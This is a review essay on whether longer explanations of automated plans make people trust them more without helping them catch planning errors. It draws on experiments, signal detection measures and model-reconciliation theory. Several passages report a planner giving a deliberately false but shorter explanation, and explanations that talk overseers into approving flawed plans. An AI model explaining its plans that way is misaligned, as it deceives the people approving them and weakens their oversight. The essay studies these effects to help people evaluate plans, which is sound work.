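# Do more detailed explanations of automated plans raise trust without helping people catch planning errors?

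## What is being explained and how trust and error detection are measured

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of steps that should lead to a goal. Search algorithms do this for warehouse robots and delivery routes, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do it for errands such as booking flights or paying bills. Many of these systems also describe their plans, briefly or at length, to the people who must approve them. Designers hope that the description helps people approve good plans and stop bad ones. The worry is that a longer description mostly makes people more willing to approve plans and more confident in their judgment, while bad plans get past them as often as before.

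*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent, a language model that can operate software tools, in a simulation where no real money moved. One task was to look up the debt on a credit card from its last five digits, repay 12,000 dollars of it from a savings card, and check what would fall due in the next thirty days. The agent produced a plan with three main steps and ten sub-steps, which included logging in, looking up the debt, transferring the money and confirming the transfer. For some participants, the agent then stopped before each action, and they could press a button to proceed, type feedback, or specify a different action.

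The plan reads well, but no step finds the full credit card number, which the payment needs. A click to approve the plan doesn't show whether the person checked it and missed the gap or never checked it.

### Plans and the ways they go wrong

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a planning problem by the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, a starting state, a goal, and a cost for each action. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can run, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if running them in order from the starting state achieves the goal. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. A planner is anything that produces plans, such as a search algorithm, a robot's control software or a language model.

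Plans can fail these definitions in several ways. Some cannot be carried out because nothing earlier in the sequence has made an action's preconditions true, as with the payment without a card number. Others run to the end but miss the goal. One task used by He and colleagues required two currency trades, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan put both trades under one main step, and since the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, it made the purchase but not the sale. A plan can also reach its goal with unnecessary actions. In a television repair task, the agent's plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of its available actions. When the agent reached that step, it sent the repair request a second time.

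The remaining flaw is a false assumption. For example, a hospital robot's route may run through a door that its map shows as open but that staff lock at six. The plan is valid according to the map, and perhaps even optimal, but the map is wrong.

The person's understanding of the situation can also be wrong. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot takes a roundabout path because its protruding arm might hit a wall on the direct one. An observer who does not know about the arm would reasonably object that the route is needlessly long. An explanation can help by telling the observer where their understanding differs from the robot's, which researchers call model reconciliation. Because the plan is sound, greater acceptance would be the right result.

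Deciding which plans are flawed is a judgment. He and colleagues scored plans from 1 to 5 and treated only a 5 as high quality, so a plan that covered every requirement but got one detail wrong did not qualify. The credit card plan scored 3, yet when nobody intervened, 78% of the runs on that task still ended in a result that the researchers scored as correct. Trusting that plan was therefore a mistake according to the plan score, even though the result was usually correct.

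### What "more detail" can mean

"Detail" can mean at least five different things, as the card payment shows. The agent could use more words to say the same thing. It could break the transfer into smaller steps, such as opening a form, entering the amount and confirming, which gives the reader more places to look. The plan format in this study allowed three levels of nesting. The agent could also add reasons, such as why the money comes from savings, or alternatives, such as paying half now. Or it could state its uncertainty, for example that only five digits of the card number are known. Only this last addition points directly to the flaw, and any of the others could double the plan's length without helping the reader find it. Depending on its kind, detail may raise or lower the verification cost, which is the time and effort it takes to check whether a plan is right.

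Experiments often change several of these together. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a language model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The study tested answers rather than plans, but its design is a useful example. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the reasoning trace (the text a model generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The traces and summaries differ in length, content and authorship, since DeepSeek R1 generated the traces and GPT-4o-mini condensed them. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. If people accept more answers after reading a full trace than after a summary, the cause might be the extra length, a calculation that the summary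 dropped, or a different style of prose. Such comparisons can show designers which kind of explanation worked better, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of detail itself.

### Four things that go by the name of trust

Stated trust is what people report on a rating scale. He and colleagues measured it once, after all the tasks, with a questionnaire about the system's reliability, its predictability, its developers' intentions and trust in general. Confidence is how sure a person feels about a particular judgment or plan. Acceptance is a behavior, measured as the share of plans that people approve or follow, and it must be counted separately for sound and flawed plans. Error detection is the share of flawed plans that people reject or correct. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is usually called overreliance.

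Trust, reliance and error detection need separate measures because one may not reflect another. He and colleagues warn that trust and reliance "cannot be viewed as a direct reflection of each other." A person may trust a system and still decide alone because they would be blamed for a mistake. An explanation that exposes a bad step may lead its reader to reject the plan but think better of the system for showing its reasoning. A long, fluent explanation may make someone more confident without changing which plans they approve.

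The overall approval rate is ambiguous unless it is reported separately for good and bad plans. If approvals rise from 60% to 70%, people may be rejecting fewer good plans, as the designer intended, or approving more bad ones. The error detection rate is also misleading on its own, because someone who rejects every plan has a perfect detection rate.

### Telling good judgment from leniency

Memory researchers have the same difficulty. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes, I saw that one" every time. The perfect score is not evidence of memory, because someone who remembered nothing but always said yes would get it too. To measure memory, the tester has to mix in faces that the person never saw.

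Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyze the two kinds of item together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for people who must catch an AI system's mistakes, and the framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also uses it to describe the monitoring of AI systems. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to people deciding whether to take a machine's advice, and their version can be used directly for plans.

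Suppose that each plan leaves its reader with some impression of how sound it is. Impressions vary, and those of sound plans run higher on average, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The reader approves any plan whose impression clears a personal cut-off. How well the reader can tell the plans apart depends on the distance between the curves, and this is sensitivity, written d′. Where the reader puts the cut-off is a separate matter, response bias, written c:

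d′ = z(accept sound) − z(accept flawed)

c = −½ [z(accept sound) + z(accept flawed)]

Here "accept sound" is the proportion of sound plans that people approve, and "accept flawed" is the proportion of flawed plans they approve. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell sound plans from flawed ones, and larger values mean they distinguish them better. A negative c means people lean toward accepting plans, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting them. Inspection studies often count a caught flaw as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

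Three invented cases illustrate the formulas. The last two columns give the share of correct decisions, counting both approvals of sound plans and rejections of flawed ones.

| Explanation | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | d′ | c | Right decisions if half the plans are flawed | Right decisions if 1 in 20 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% | 69% |
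| Long, only persuades | 78% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.51 | 59% | 76% |
| Long, informs | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 | 73% | 70% |

For the brief explanation, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.52. The persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates, to z-values of 0.77 and 0.25, so d′ is still 0.52. People are no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones, and only c changes. With the informative explanation, people accept as many sound plans as with the brief one but half as many flawed ones. The informative explanation would rank last in a study that reported only overall approval, and it would show no effect in one that reported only approval of sound plans.

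The last column shows why percentage correct can mislead. When only one plan in twenty is flawed, the persuasive explanation scores highest because it leads people to approve more plans, and nearly all the plans are good. But among 1,000 such plans, people approve 30 of the 50 flawed ones with the persuasive explanation, compared with 25 with the brief explanation and about 12 with the informative one. Whether the higher score is worth the extra missed errors depends on how much harm a flawed plan does. A tendency to accept plans is not a mistake in itself. Berger and colleagues show that when the machine is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice improves the combined result, though this is different from spotting errors.

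Scores for calibrated trust and false trust also depend on how many of the plans are flawed. He et al. count trust as calibrated when a participant trusts a high-quality plan or distrusts any other. Three of their six tasks came with flawed plans, so a participant who trusted every plan as given would score one half without reading any of them. Palod et al. define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. In the brief case above, that share is 42% when half the plans are flawed and 7% when a tenth are, although people behave identically.

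Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that d′ is free of response bias only if the signal and noise distributions are both normal and have equal variance. Testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, which is a good reason to ask people how sound a plan looks as well as whether they approve it. Having few trials also makes d′ harder to calculate. Someone who rejects all four flawed plans has an acceptance rate of zero for those plans, and z of zero is minus infinity. The usual correction, described in WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection*, replaces 0 with 1/N and 1 with (N−1)/N, where N is the number of trials. With four sound and four flawed plans, this gives someone who judges every plan correctly a d′ of only 1.35.

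The separation is worth these complications because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still see the faults as well as before but have become more willing to pass items, so measures to improve their ability to detect faults would fail. If long explanations likewise make people more willing to approve plans without making errors harder to see, clearer text will not help much.

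### What a test of the claim needs

The claim is that more detail raises trust but leaves error detection unchanged, so a test has to measure both in the same people. It needs a mix of sound and flawed plans, with the flaws established by some standard other than the participants' opinion. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because people who trust everything look like good judges when the system is nearly perfect. This design is less realistic, since few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. The acceptance rates from such a study therefore do not transfer to daily use, though the difference in d′ between two explanations may.

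A study has to vary the detail of the explanation while keeping the plan the same, and preferably vary one kind of detail at a time. Participants also have to rely on the explanation. Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates, who could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them, reasoning that people who can work out the answer don't need an explanation. They paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, because people with nothing at stake may accept or reject answers without reading them.

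Finally, the study must let people reject a plan and must record each rejection, because a rating of trust or helpfulness cannot stand in for one. If participants can edit plans, as some could in He and colleagues' study, researchers must also score the edits to sound plans, since a person who rewrites everything will repair some flaws and introduce others. Researchers also cannot tell from a rejection alone whether the person found the flaw or disliked the plan for an unrelated reason, but they can easily find out by asking the person to point to the bad step.

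## Why a longer explanation could persuade without helping people check

Researchers in automated planning have a precise theory of what an explanation of a plan should do, in which extra length is a drawback. The theory describes step by step how an explanation changes someone's mind about a plan, and the same steps work just as well when the plan is bad.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

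Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) set out the theory in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The planner has a model of the planning problem, M_R, and the person has another, M_H, which may be simpler or out of date. The planner finds a plan π that is optimal in M_R. If π is also optimal in M_H, the person needs no explanation. Otherwise the person believes that π won't work or that a better plan exists, and asks why the planner chose π.

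An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. Each correction adds or removes one item, such as a single precondition of a single action, and it must agree with the planner's model. Write M′ for the person's model after the corrections. The explanation is complete when

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

where C(π, M′) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model and C*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Someone who accepts the corrections can then find no better plan.

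Take an invented hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The main corridor is 40 meters long and the way through the courtyard is 90. The robot goes through the courtyard because its map shows the main corridor as blocked. The nurse who approves its routes has a map on which the corridor is open. Her map also differs from the robot's in three other places: it gives the courtyard path as 100 meters, it shows a working lift upstairs that the robot's map lists as out of service, and it has a storeroom in its old position. The robot could offer her any of these explanations:

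- A plan patch contains only the corrections that concern actions in the plan. Here that is the true length of the courtyard path, which leaves the nurse wondering why the robot ignored a 40-meter corridor.
- A model patch contains every difference between the models. All four corrections together do explain the detour, but three of them have nothing to do with it.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. Here it is one sentence: the main corridor is blocked.

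One argument within the theory favors including more than the minimum. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Its tucking action does both, but a new operator knows none of this. The single correction that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan. If the operator later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the operator now expects a separate crouch. A "monotonic" explanation makes two corrections, and the plan then still looks justified whatever else the operator learns about the robot's model.

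Short explanations are also hard to compute. Chakraborti and colleagues took standard planning problems and randomly removed parts of the person's model, so that it differed from the planner's. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences, the minimally complete explanation needed only two or three corrections, but finding it took 48 seconds in one instance and nearly two hours in another. Listing all ten differences takes almost no computation. A designer may therefore list every difference because it is easier, regardless of what the reader needs.

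Critics have mostly attacked the theory's assumptions. The 2017 paper assumes that the planner knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the planner. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption of a known model unrealistic, since few people would tell a robot everything they believe about their home. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) doubts that explanations need optimal plans. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations can tie for shortest, and that users value some of them more than others. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) raises the objection most relevant to trust, that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with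 a complete model, so each should be able to correct the other.

### When the planner's map is wrong

Now suppose workmen clear the corridor in the morning, but the robot still uses yesterday's map. The nurse's map is right, and the detour is 50 meters longer than necessary. The robot repeats its earlier explanation word for word. If she believes it, she changes her map to match the robot's, sees the detour as the best route, and approves it. The explanation would then have led her to give up a true belief and a good objection.

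The definition of completeness allows this because it compares the plan only with the alternatives in M′, while the plan's quality depends on the actual building. A complete explanation therefore makes a sound plan and a flawed one look equally good to a reader who accepts the corrections without checking them. In signal detection terms, it moves the response bias c toward acceptance without increasing d′.

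Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a case in which a false explanation works better than a true one. A member of a rescue team takes a winding route through a building after an earthquake, and a teammate with the old floor plan asks why. A true answer must list every pile of rubble. Falsely saying that one particular door is blocked accounts for the route just as well and is shorter. The original theory rules out such lies by requiring every correction to agree with the planner's model, but it does not rule out honest mistakes in that model. Sreedharan and colleagues, discussing deliberate lies, note that a robot confident of its information may still have a faulty sensor.

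The theory is more encouraging if the nurse's map is accurate, because every difference between the two maps is then the robot's error. The minimally complete explanation then contains only false statements, each of which she has some reason to doubt, so it is in effect a list of what to check. A nurse who walked down the corridor ten minutes ago will reject the robot's claim about it at once, and she is more likely to notice that claim alone than among the four items of the model patch.

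Some systems let people reject parts of an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant demonstrated on firefighting, which proposed a plan with unexpected steps for notifying a fire chief. Asked why, it listed two preconditions missing from the commander's model: someone must alert the chief before sending out rescuers and before sending out big engines. The commander accepted the requirement for rescuers but rejected the one for engines, and the system revised its plan accordingly. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue procedure based on the same idea, in which the person's side can refuse a correction, report that the plan still fails, or answer with a shorter plan.

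This depends on the person knowing something the planner does not. If the nurse and the robot both believe a door is open, but staff lock it at six, their maps agree and there is nothing to reconcile. She would need a different sort of detail, such as when someone last confirmed the door's status, which the theory doesn't include. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran the first test on people in a follow-up with the same main title. It can't settle the matter, because the plans they used were sometimes longer than necessary but never impossible to carry out.

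### Words that persuade without informing

Psychologists have found that people sometimes respond to the mere presence of an explanation, whereas model reconciliation assumes that they take in its content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters ask 120 people at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.

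The groups were small, so the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between nine and fourteen people out of fifteen. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) also challenged the interpretation. It repeated the copying-machine requests with several kinds of reason, and its first study, of 82 people, found less compliance with some kinds than others, which is hard to explain if people ignore what they hear. Still, the original pattern suggests that empty detail in a plan should win approval when the stakes seem low, and should stop working when the reader has something to lose.

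Length can also make an explanation seem better. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3. Some explanations were good, and others were circular, merely restating the finding. The researchers lengthened some of them with wording that added nothing of value. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while good explanations averaged 0.58 and circular ones −0.13. Length therefore raised ratings about a third as much as quality did, and people could still tell good explanations from bad ones.

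Irrelevant sentences about the brain also raised ratings, by about as much as length did and independently of length. When people compared two explanations side by side, they generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. This kind of technical detail may therefore lower sensitivity (d′) as well as shift response bias (c).

One reason may be that detail looks like a sign of competence. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that mentioning the brain makes an explanation look like the product of a proper scientific process, and readers could treat length as a sign of effort in the same way. That is reasonable with a human colleague, since someone who hasn't thought a task through will struggle to write ten sensible sub-steps for it. But a language model can write ten fluent sub-steps for a bad plan as easily as for a good one, as in the credit card plan that had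 no card number, so the length of its plans is much weaker evidence of competence.

Detail may also make readers feel that they understand more than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was only 28 people, but a gain of two percentage points can hardly justify that much extra confidence. Length alone can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

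### Explanations that the reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick.

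The argument explains why results from published studies are mixed. Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons of people using an AI with people alone and the AI alone. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people using the AI did not do better than both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they did equally well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence score. In all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, people using the AI did better than both.

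This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the studies' results. The five successes involve mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involve forecasts that no explanation could settle, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The pattern may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the explanations. Fok and Weld also say that verification is a matter of degree and depends on the reader's knowledge, and that chance limits what anyone can verify about the future.

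Plans are a promising case for the argument because a list of steps is like a path through a maze. A reader who knows the preconditions can go through the steps in order and check whether each one can run and whether the last one reaches the goal. It is harder to check that a plan is optimal. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must name the one closest to the start. They conjecture that drawing the path to the chosen exit would not help people, but that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would. Even that works only if the reader can see, or trusts, that each path is the shortest to its exit. False assumptions are harder still to catch. A nurse who reads "the main corridor is blocked" knows what to verify, but she can't verify it from her desk without further evidence, such as a recent photograph of the corridor.

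On this account, an explanation need not describe how the system reached its answer. A justification that the system invented afterwards can help if the reader can test it. Showing all the numerical weights of a large model would represent its workings exactly, but it wouldn't help anyone check a single decision.

Fok and Weld's theory faces several objections. An explanation can help by exposing a bad reason, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but think it is rare, because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons and sometimes reach right answers for wrong reasons. Stated uncertainty is harder for their theory to explain. If a planner tends to report more uncertainty about its flawed plans, a reader can hold those plans back without verifying anything. Palod and colleagues also found that giving people arguments both for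 and against an answer improved their judgment of problems that most of them could not solve. Fok and Weld could reply that such arguments allow partial verification. But if every explanation that helps counts as partly verifiable, no experiment could prove the theory wrong. To test it, researchers would have to measure how easy an explanation is to check before they see whether it improves decisions.

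### When checking is worth the trouble

Even an easily checked explanation won't help people catch errors if they don't check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies a cost-benefit framework from behavioral economics to how people decide whether to rely on an AI. In this framework, people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort, then do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or accept it. An explanation that doesn't change the effort shouldn't change overreliance either, which would account for many of the disappointing results of earlier studies.

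An illustration makes the trade-off clearer, with all numbers invented. Let p be the reader's estimate of the chance that the plan is flawed, q the chance that checking reveals the flaw, L the loss if a flawed plan goes ahead, and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > k

Let checking catch 80% of flaws, and let the reader's time be worth 50 cents a minute.

| Explanation | Believed chance of a flaw | Time to check | Cost of checking | Expected saving if the loss is $100 | Smallest loss that justifies checking |
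|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 in 20 | 10 min | $5 | $4 | $125 |
| Long, with more text to read | 1 in 20 | 14 min | $7 | $4 | $175 |
| Long and reassuring | 1 in 40 | 14 min | $7 | $2 | $350 |
| Long, pointing to the doubtful step | 1 in 20 | 2 min | $1 | $4 | $25 |

With $100 at stake, only the reader whose explanation points to the doubtful step will check, but with $12,000 at stake, as in the credit card task, everyone should. The kind of detail affects whether people should check only at intermediate stakes. The reassuring explanation takes longer to check and makes the reader think a flaw is less likely, although the plan is no better.

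Pointing readers to one step can also make them miss flaws elsewhere. If the highlighted step is the flawed one only 30% of the time, a reader who checks nothing else will catch at most 30% of flaws. That is an improvement for readers who would not have checked at all, but a loss for those who would have checked the whole plan and caught 80%.

The same arithmetic applies to laboratory studies. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents per correct judgment, so even participants who knew that half the answers were wrong would gain only about 10 cents on average by checking an answer (0.5 × 0.8 × $0.25), which is worth 12 seconds of work at the rate above. But participants also try hard out of interest or pride, and nobody works through a formula before reading a plan. Fok and Weld mention that some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others. The framework is therefore most useful for predicting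 the direction of a change, and it can explain any result after the fact unless the researchers measure checking time.

### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in what should happen when an experimenter keeps the plan the same and makes the explanation more detailed.

| Account | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | d′ | When the effect should appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by length | More | More | Unchanged, or lower with irrelevant technical detail | Even when the added words are padding, and mostly at low stakes |
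| Model reconciliation | More, if the plan looked odd | More, unless the reader knows better | Higher only for readers with knowledge of their own | As soon as the one relevant correction is present |
| Verifiability | Same or more | Fewer | Higher | Only for flaws that the added detail lets the reader check |
| Cost-benefit | About the same | Fewer if checking gets quicker, more if it gets slower | Follows checking time | Mostly at middling stakes |

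Stated trust rises under the persuasion account and could rise under any of the others, so a rise doesn't show which account is correct. A flat d′ is also ambiguous, because it might mean that detail only persuades, that the added text contained nothing checkable, or that the stakes were too low for anyone to bother checking. Experiments on language model answers have produced different patterns. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas the arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' study improved discrimination.

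An experiment could separate the accounts by giving one group a brief explanation, a second group the same content padded to twice the length, and a third group an explanation as long as the padded one but with the added facts needed to find the flaw. It would also vary the stakes and record how long people spend on each plan. If the padded version raises acceptance as much as the informative one, and people spend no longer on flawed plans than on sound ones, then the added length itself persuades people.

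## Experiments in which people judge a planner's plan

The most direct test of an explanation is to show people plans, explain some of them, and count how many good plans people approve and how many bad ones they reject. Researchers have rarely done this, and most have shown people only plans that would work. We can therefore learn from their experiments how explanations affect trust in a good planner, but very little about whether explanations help people catch a bad planner's mistakes.

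### A robot that moves balls between rooms

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans, some of them wrong, for a robot with two grippers that had to carry balls to particular rooms. A plan was wrong if the robot could not carry out one of the steps or if a ball finished in the wrong room. Checking a plan means keeping track of where the robot is, what each gripper holds and where each ball is. A typical plan for four balls in four rooms has ten steps.

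Each participant judged eight plans in random order, two from each of four planners. One planner was Fast Downward, a conventional search program, and its plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, a language model, and half of their plans were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones. They also rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7, once after seeing the plan and again after seeing more information about it.

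| Planner | What participants saw before deciding | Plans judged correctly (of 2) | Trust, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | The plan | 1.76 | 5.68, 6.27 |
| Language model | The plan | 1.52 | 3.97, 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | The plan, a verdict on it and the reason | 1.76 | No significant difference from the plain language model |
| Language model with revision | The plan and a revised version | 1.38 | 4.12, 4.45 |

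The explanations raised the score from 1.52 to 1.76 (p = 0.020), or about seven more correct decisions out of 60. But they also told participants the answer: the explanation of a bad plan began "This plan is wrong because" and named the steps the robot had missed. The researchers wrote these texts by hand, knowing which plans were wrong. Participants read the verdict before deciding, whereas with the plain language model they learned it afterwards. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a reliable report of an error, and a planner that could write such a report could reject the plan instead of proposing it.

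Participants got 12% of these decisions wrong even though the verdict was on the screen, perhaps because they skimmed the text or didn't believe it.

The comparison of trust is fairer because, by the second rating, participants had seen the verdict with both the plain and the explained plans, which then differed only in the reason. Adding the reason made no significant difference to trust. This counts against the idea that explanations raise trust by themselves, but participants found out after each plan whether it was right, which is better evidence about a planner than any explanation. Few people who approve plans in everyday life get such quick feedback.

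The scores also allow a rough estimate of how well people caught errors without help. All of the search program's plans were right, so its score of 1.76 means that people accepted 88% of them. If they accepted the language model's sound plans equally often, its score of 1.52 means that they rejected about 64% of its flawed ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. But they trusted the language model less, so they may have accepted fewer of its sound plans and caught more of the flawed ones. Chen and colleagues report only the combined score, so we can't tell which happened.

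With the revision feature, participants chose one of two steps in the plan, and the language model rewrote everything from that step on. The new plan could still be wrong. In one example, rewriting from the second step produced a correct plan, but rewriting from the fifth did not. Participants judged fewer plans correctly than with the language model alone (1.38 against 1.52) and gave higher trust ratings afterwards (4.45 against 3.85). Neither difference is statistically significant, but together they fit the researchers' suggestion that people assume a revised plan has improved and check it less carefully.

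This study meets more of the requirements for a good test than any other in this section. It mixes sound and flawed plans, defines the flaws independently of the participants' opinions, records rejections, pays participants for accuracy, and measures trust in the same people. However, none of its explanations leaves the judgment to the reader. A repeat of the study could easily fix this by listing the positions of the robot and the balls after each step, without a verdict, and asking participants for every decision before revealing whether the plan was right.

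### Search and rescue with an out-of-date map

The user studies of model reconciliation, in which an explanation corrects a person's picture of the world, used a game. Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play the commander of a robot searching a damaged building. The commander's map dated from before the disaster, while the robot knew which passages were now blocked by rubble. On each of 12 maps, the game drew the robot's route on the commander's map, and the player decided whether it was the best route or just a workable one. Players who were unsure could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map, or move on to the next map.

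Players gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Passing left their score unchanged. Players were also threatened with a 400-point penalty for approving a route that the robot could not follow. Ignoring that penalty, a blind guess earned 15 points on average, and an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about seven percentage points. With the penalty included, passing was better than guessing for a player who believed that more than about one route in 28 was impossible.

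In fact, none of the routes was impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues added the threat only to stop players from gambling on plans they didn't understand. Players also had no button for calling a route impossible, so the closest they could come to rejecting one was to pass.

When a player asked about one of the robot's best routes, the game randomly showed a model patch (every difference between the two maps), a minimally complete explanation (the fewest corrections that prove the route best) or a plan patch (only the corrections that concern the route itself). On four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both figures), the plan patch proved only that the robot could get through. Players who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" right. They recognized the best routes after a complete explanation, and they also answered correctly on the maps where the corrections showed only that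 the route was workable. This suggests that they understood what the corrections proved and were not just reassured by getting an explanation.

However, the answer key depended on the explanation. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "best". After an incomplete one, on those four or five maps, the right answer was "workable", although the route was the same and was the best available. A player who believed every correction and reasoned properly from it would have scored perfectly. The game therefore tested whether people understood the explanations and gave them no reason to doubt one. Sreedharan and colleagues later summarized the result as showing that most participants correctly identified whether plans were valid and optimal, but every plan was valid, so the experiment could not show whether people can identify invalid ones.

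All of the explanations were true, because every correction matched the robot's map, which was correct. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people whether it is acceptable for a robot to give an untrue explanation, but not whether they could recognize one.

Some routes had the milder flaw of being longer than necessary. On half of the maps, the game could show a route that looked best on the commander's old map, or a compromise between that route and the robot's best one. In an earlier version of the paper, the average plan cost was 16 for routes chosen to match the old map, 8.5 for compromise routes and 5.5 for the robot's best routes. The compromise routes came with about one correction on average, compared with 2.5 for the best routes, and that correction was enough to make a longer route look like the best one. Critics worry about this combination of an inefficient plan and a persuasive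 explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues counted how often players asked for an explanation in these cases, but they did not report how often players realized that a shorter route existed.

Whether players asked for an explanation did not depend only on whether they needed one. About a third of the time, they asked about routes that already looked best on their own map. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) also reports this result from the same game. In about 40% of cases where the route looked needlessly long, they did not ask. The accuracy figures cover only players who asked for an explanation, so they exclude players who judged a strange-looking route without one.

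At the end, most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. That was reasonable, since the robot never made a serious mistake. But everyone could ask for explanations and each person saw a mixture of them, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the explanations increased trust or if one kind increased it more than another. The game would be a much better test if the robot's map were faulty on some rounds, since the random choice of explanation already varies the detail for a given route.

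In a companion study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Those with no limit on length mostly marked every difference, whether or not it mattered to the route. Those asked to be brief mostly found the minimal set. So people also give more detail than necessary when nothing limits the length, and the extra detail takes their reader longer to read.

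### Longer accounts of sound plans

Before the ball-moving study, three of its researchers compared explanations of robot routes in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020). They showed 100 people three grid maps, each with a route and seven versions of its explanation. One version gave no explanation. Others described a single move, with or without a reason, such as that it led to the shortest route. There were also lists of every move, of only the critical moves (those where a different choice would have mattered), and of the critical moves with reasons. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct.

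Giving the shortest route as the reason for a move clearly raised trust, but saying that the move kept more options open hardly did. People trusted the list of every move more than the list of critical moves, even though the shorter list came with a statement that all other decisions led to equivalent routes. They also preferred the full list, by 57.7% to 26.3%, although it took longer to read. The researchers suggest that the full list appeared to contain more information, and therefore more support, when it did not.

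Of the results in plan research, this one comes closest to the concern that detail raises trust without helping people catch errors. People trusted the account with more steps, although the extra steps made no difference to the route. But all three routes were optimal, and participants never had to accept or reject one. Their higher trust was therefore justified, and nobody knows whether the extra steps would also have raised trust in a bad route.

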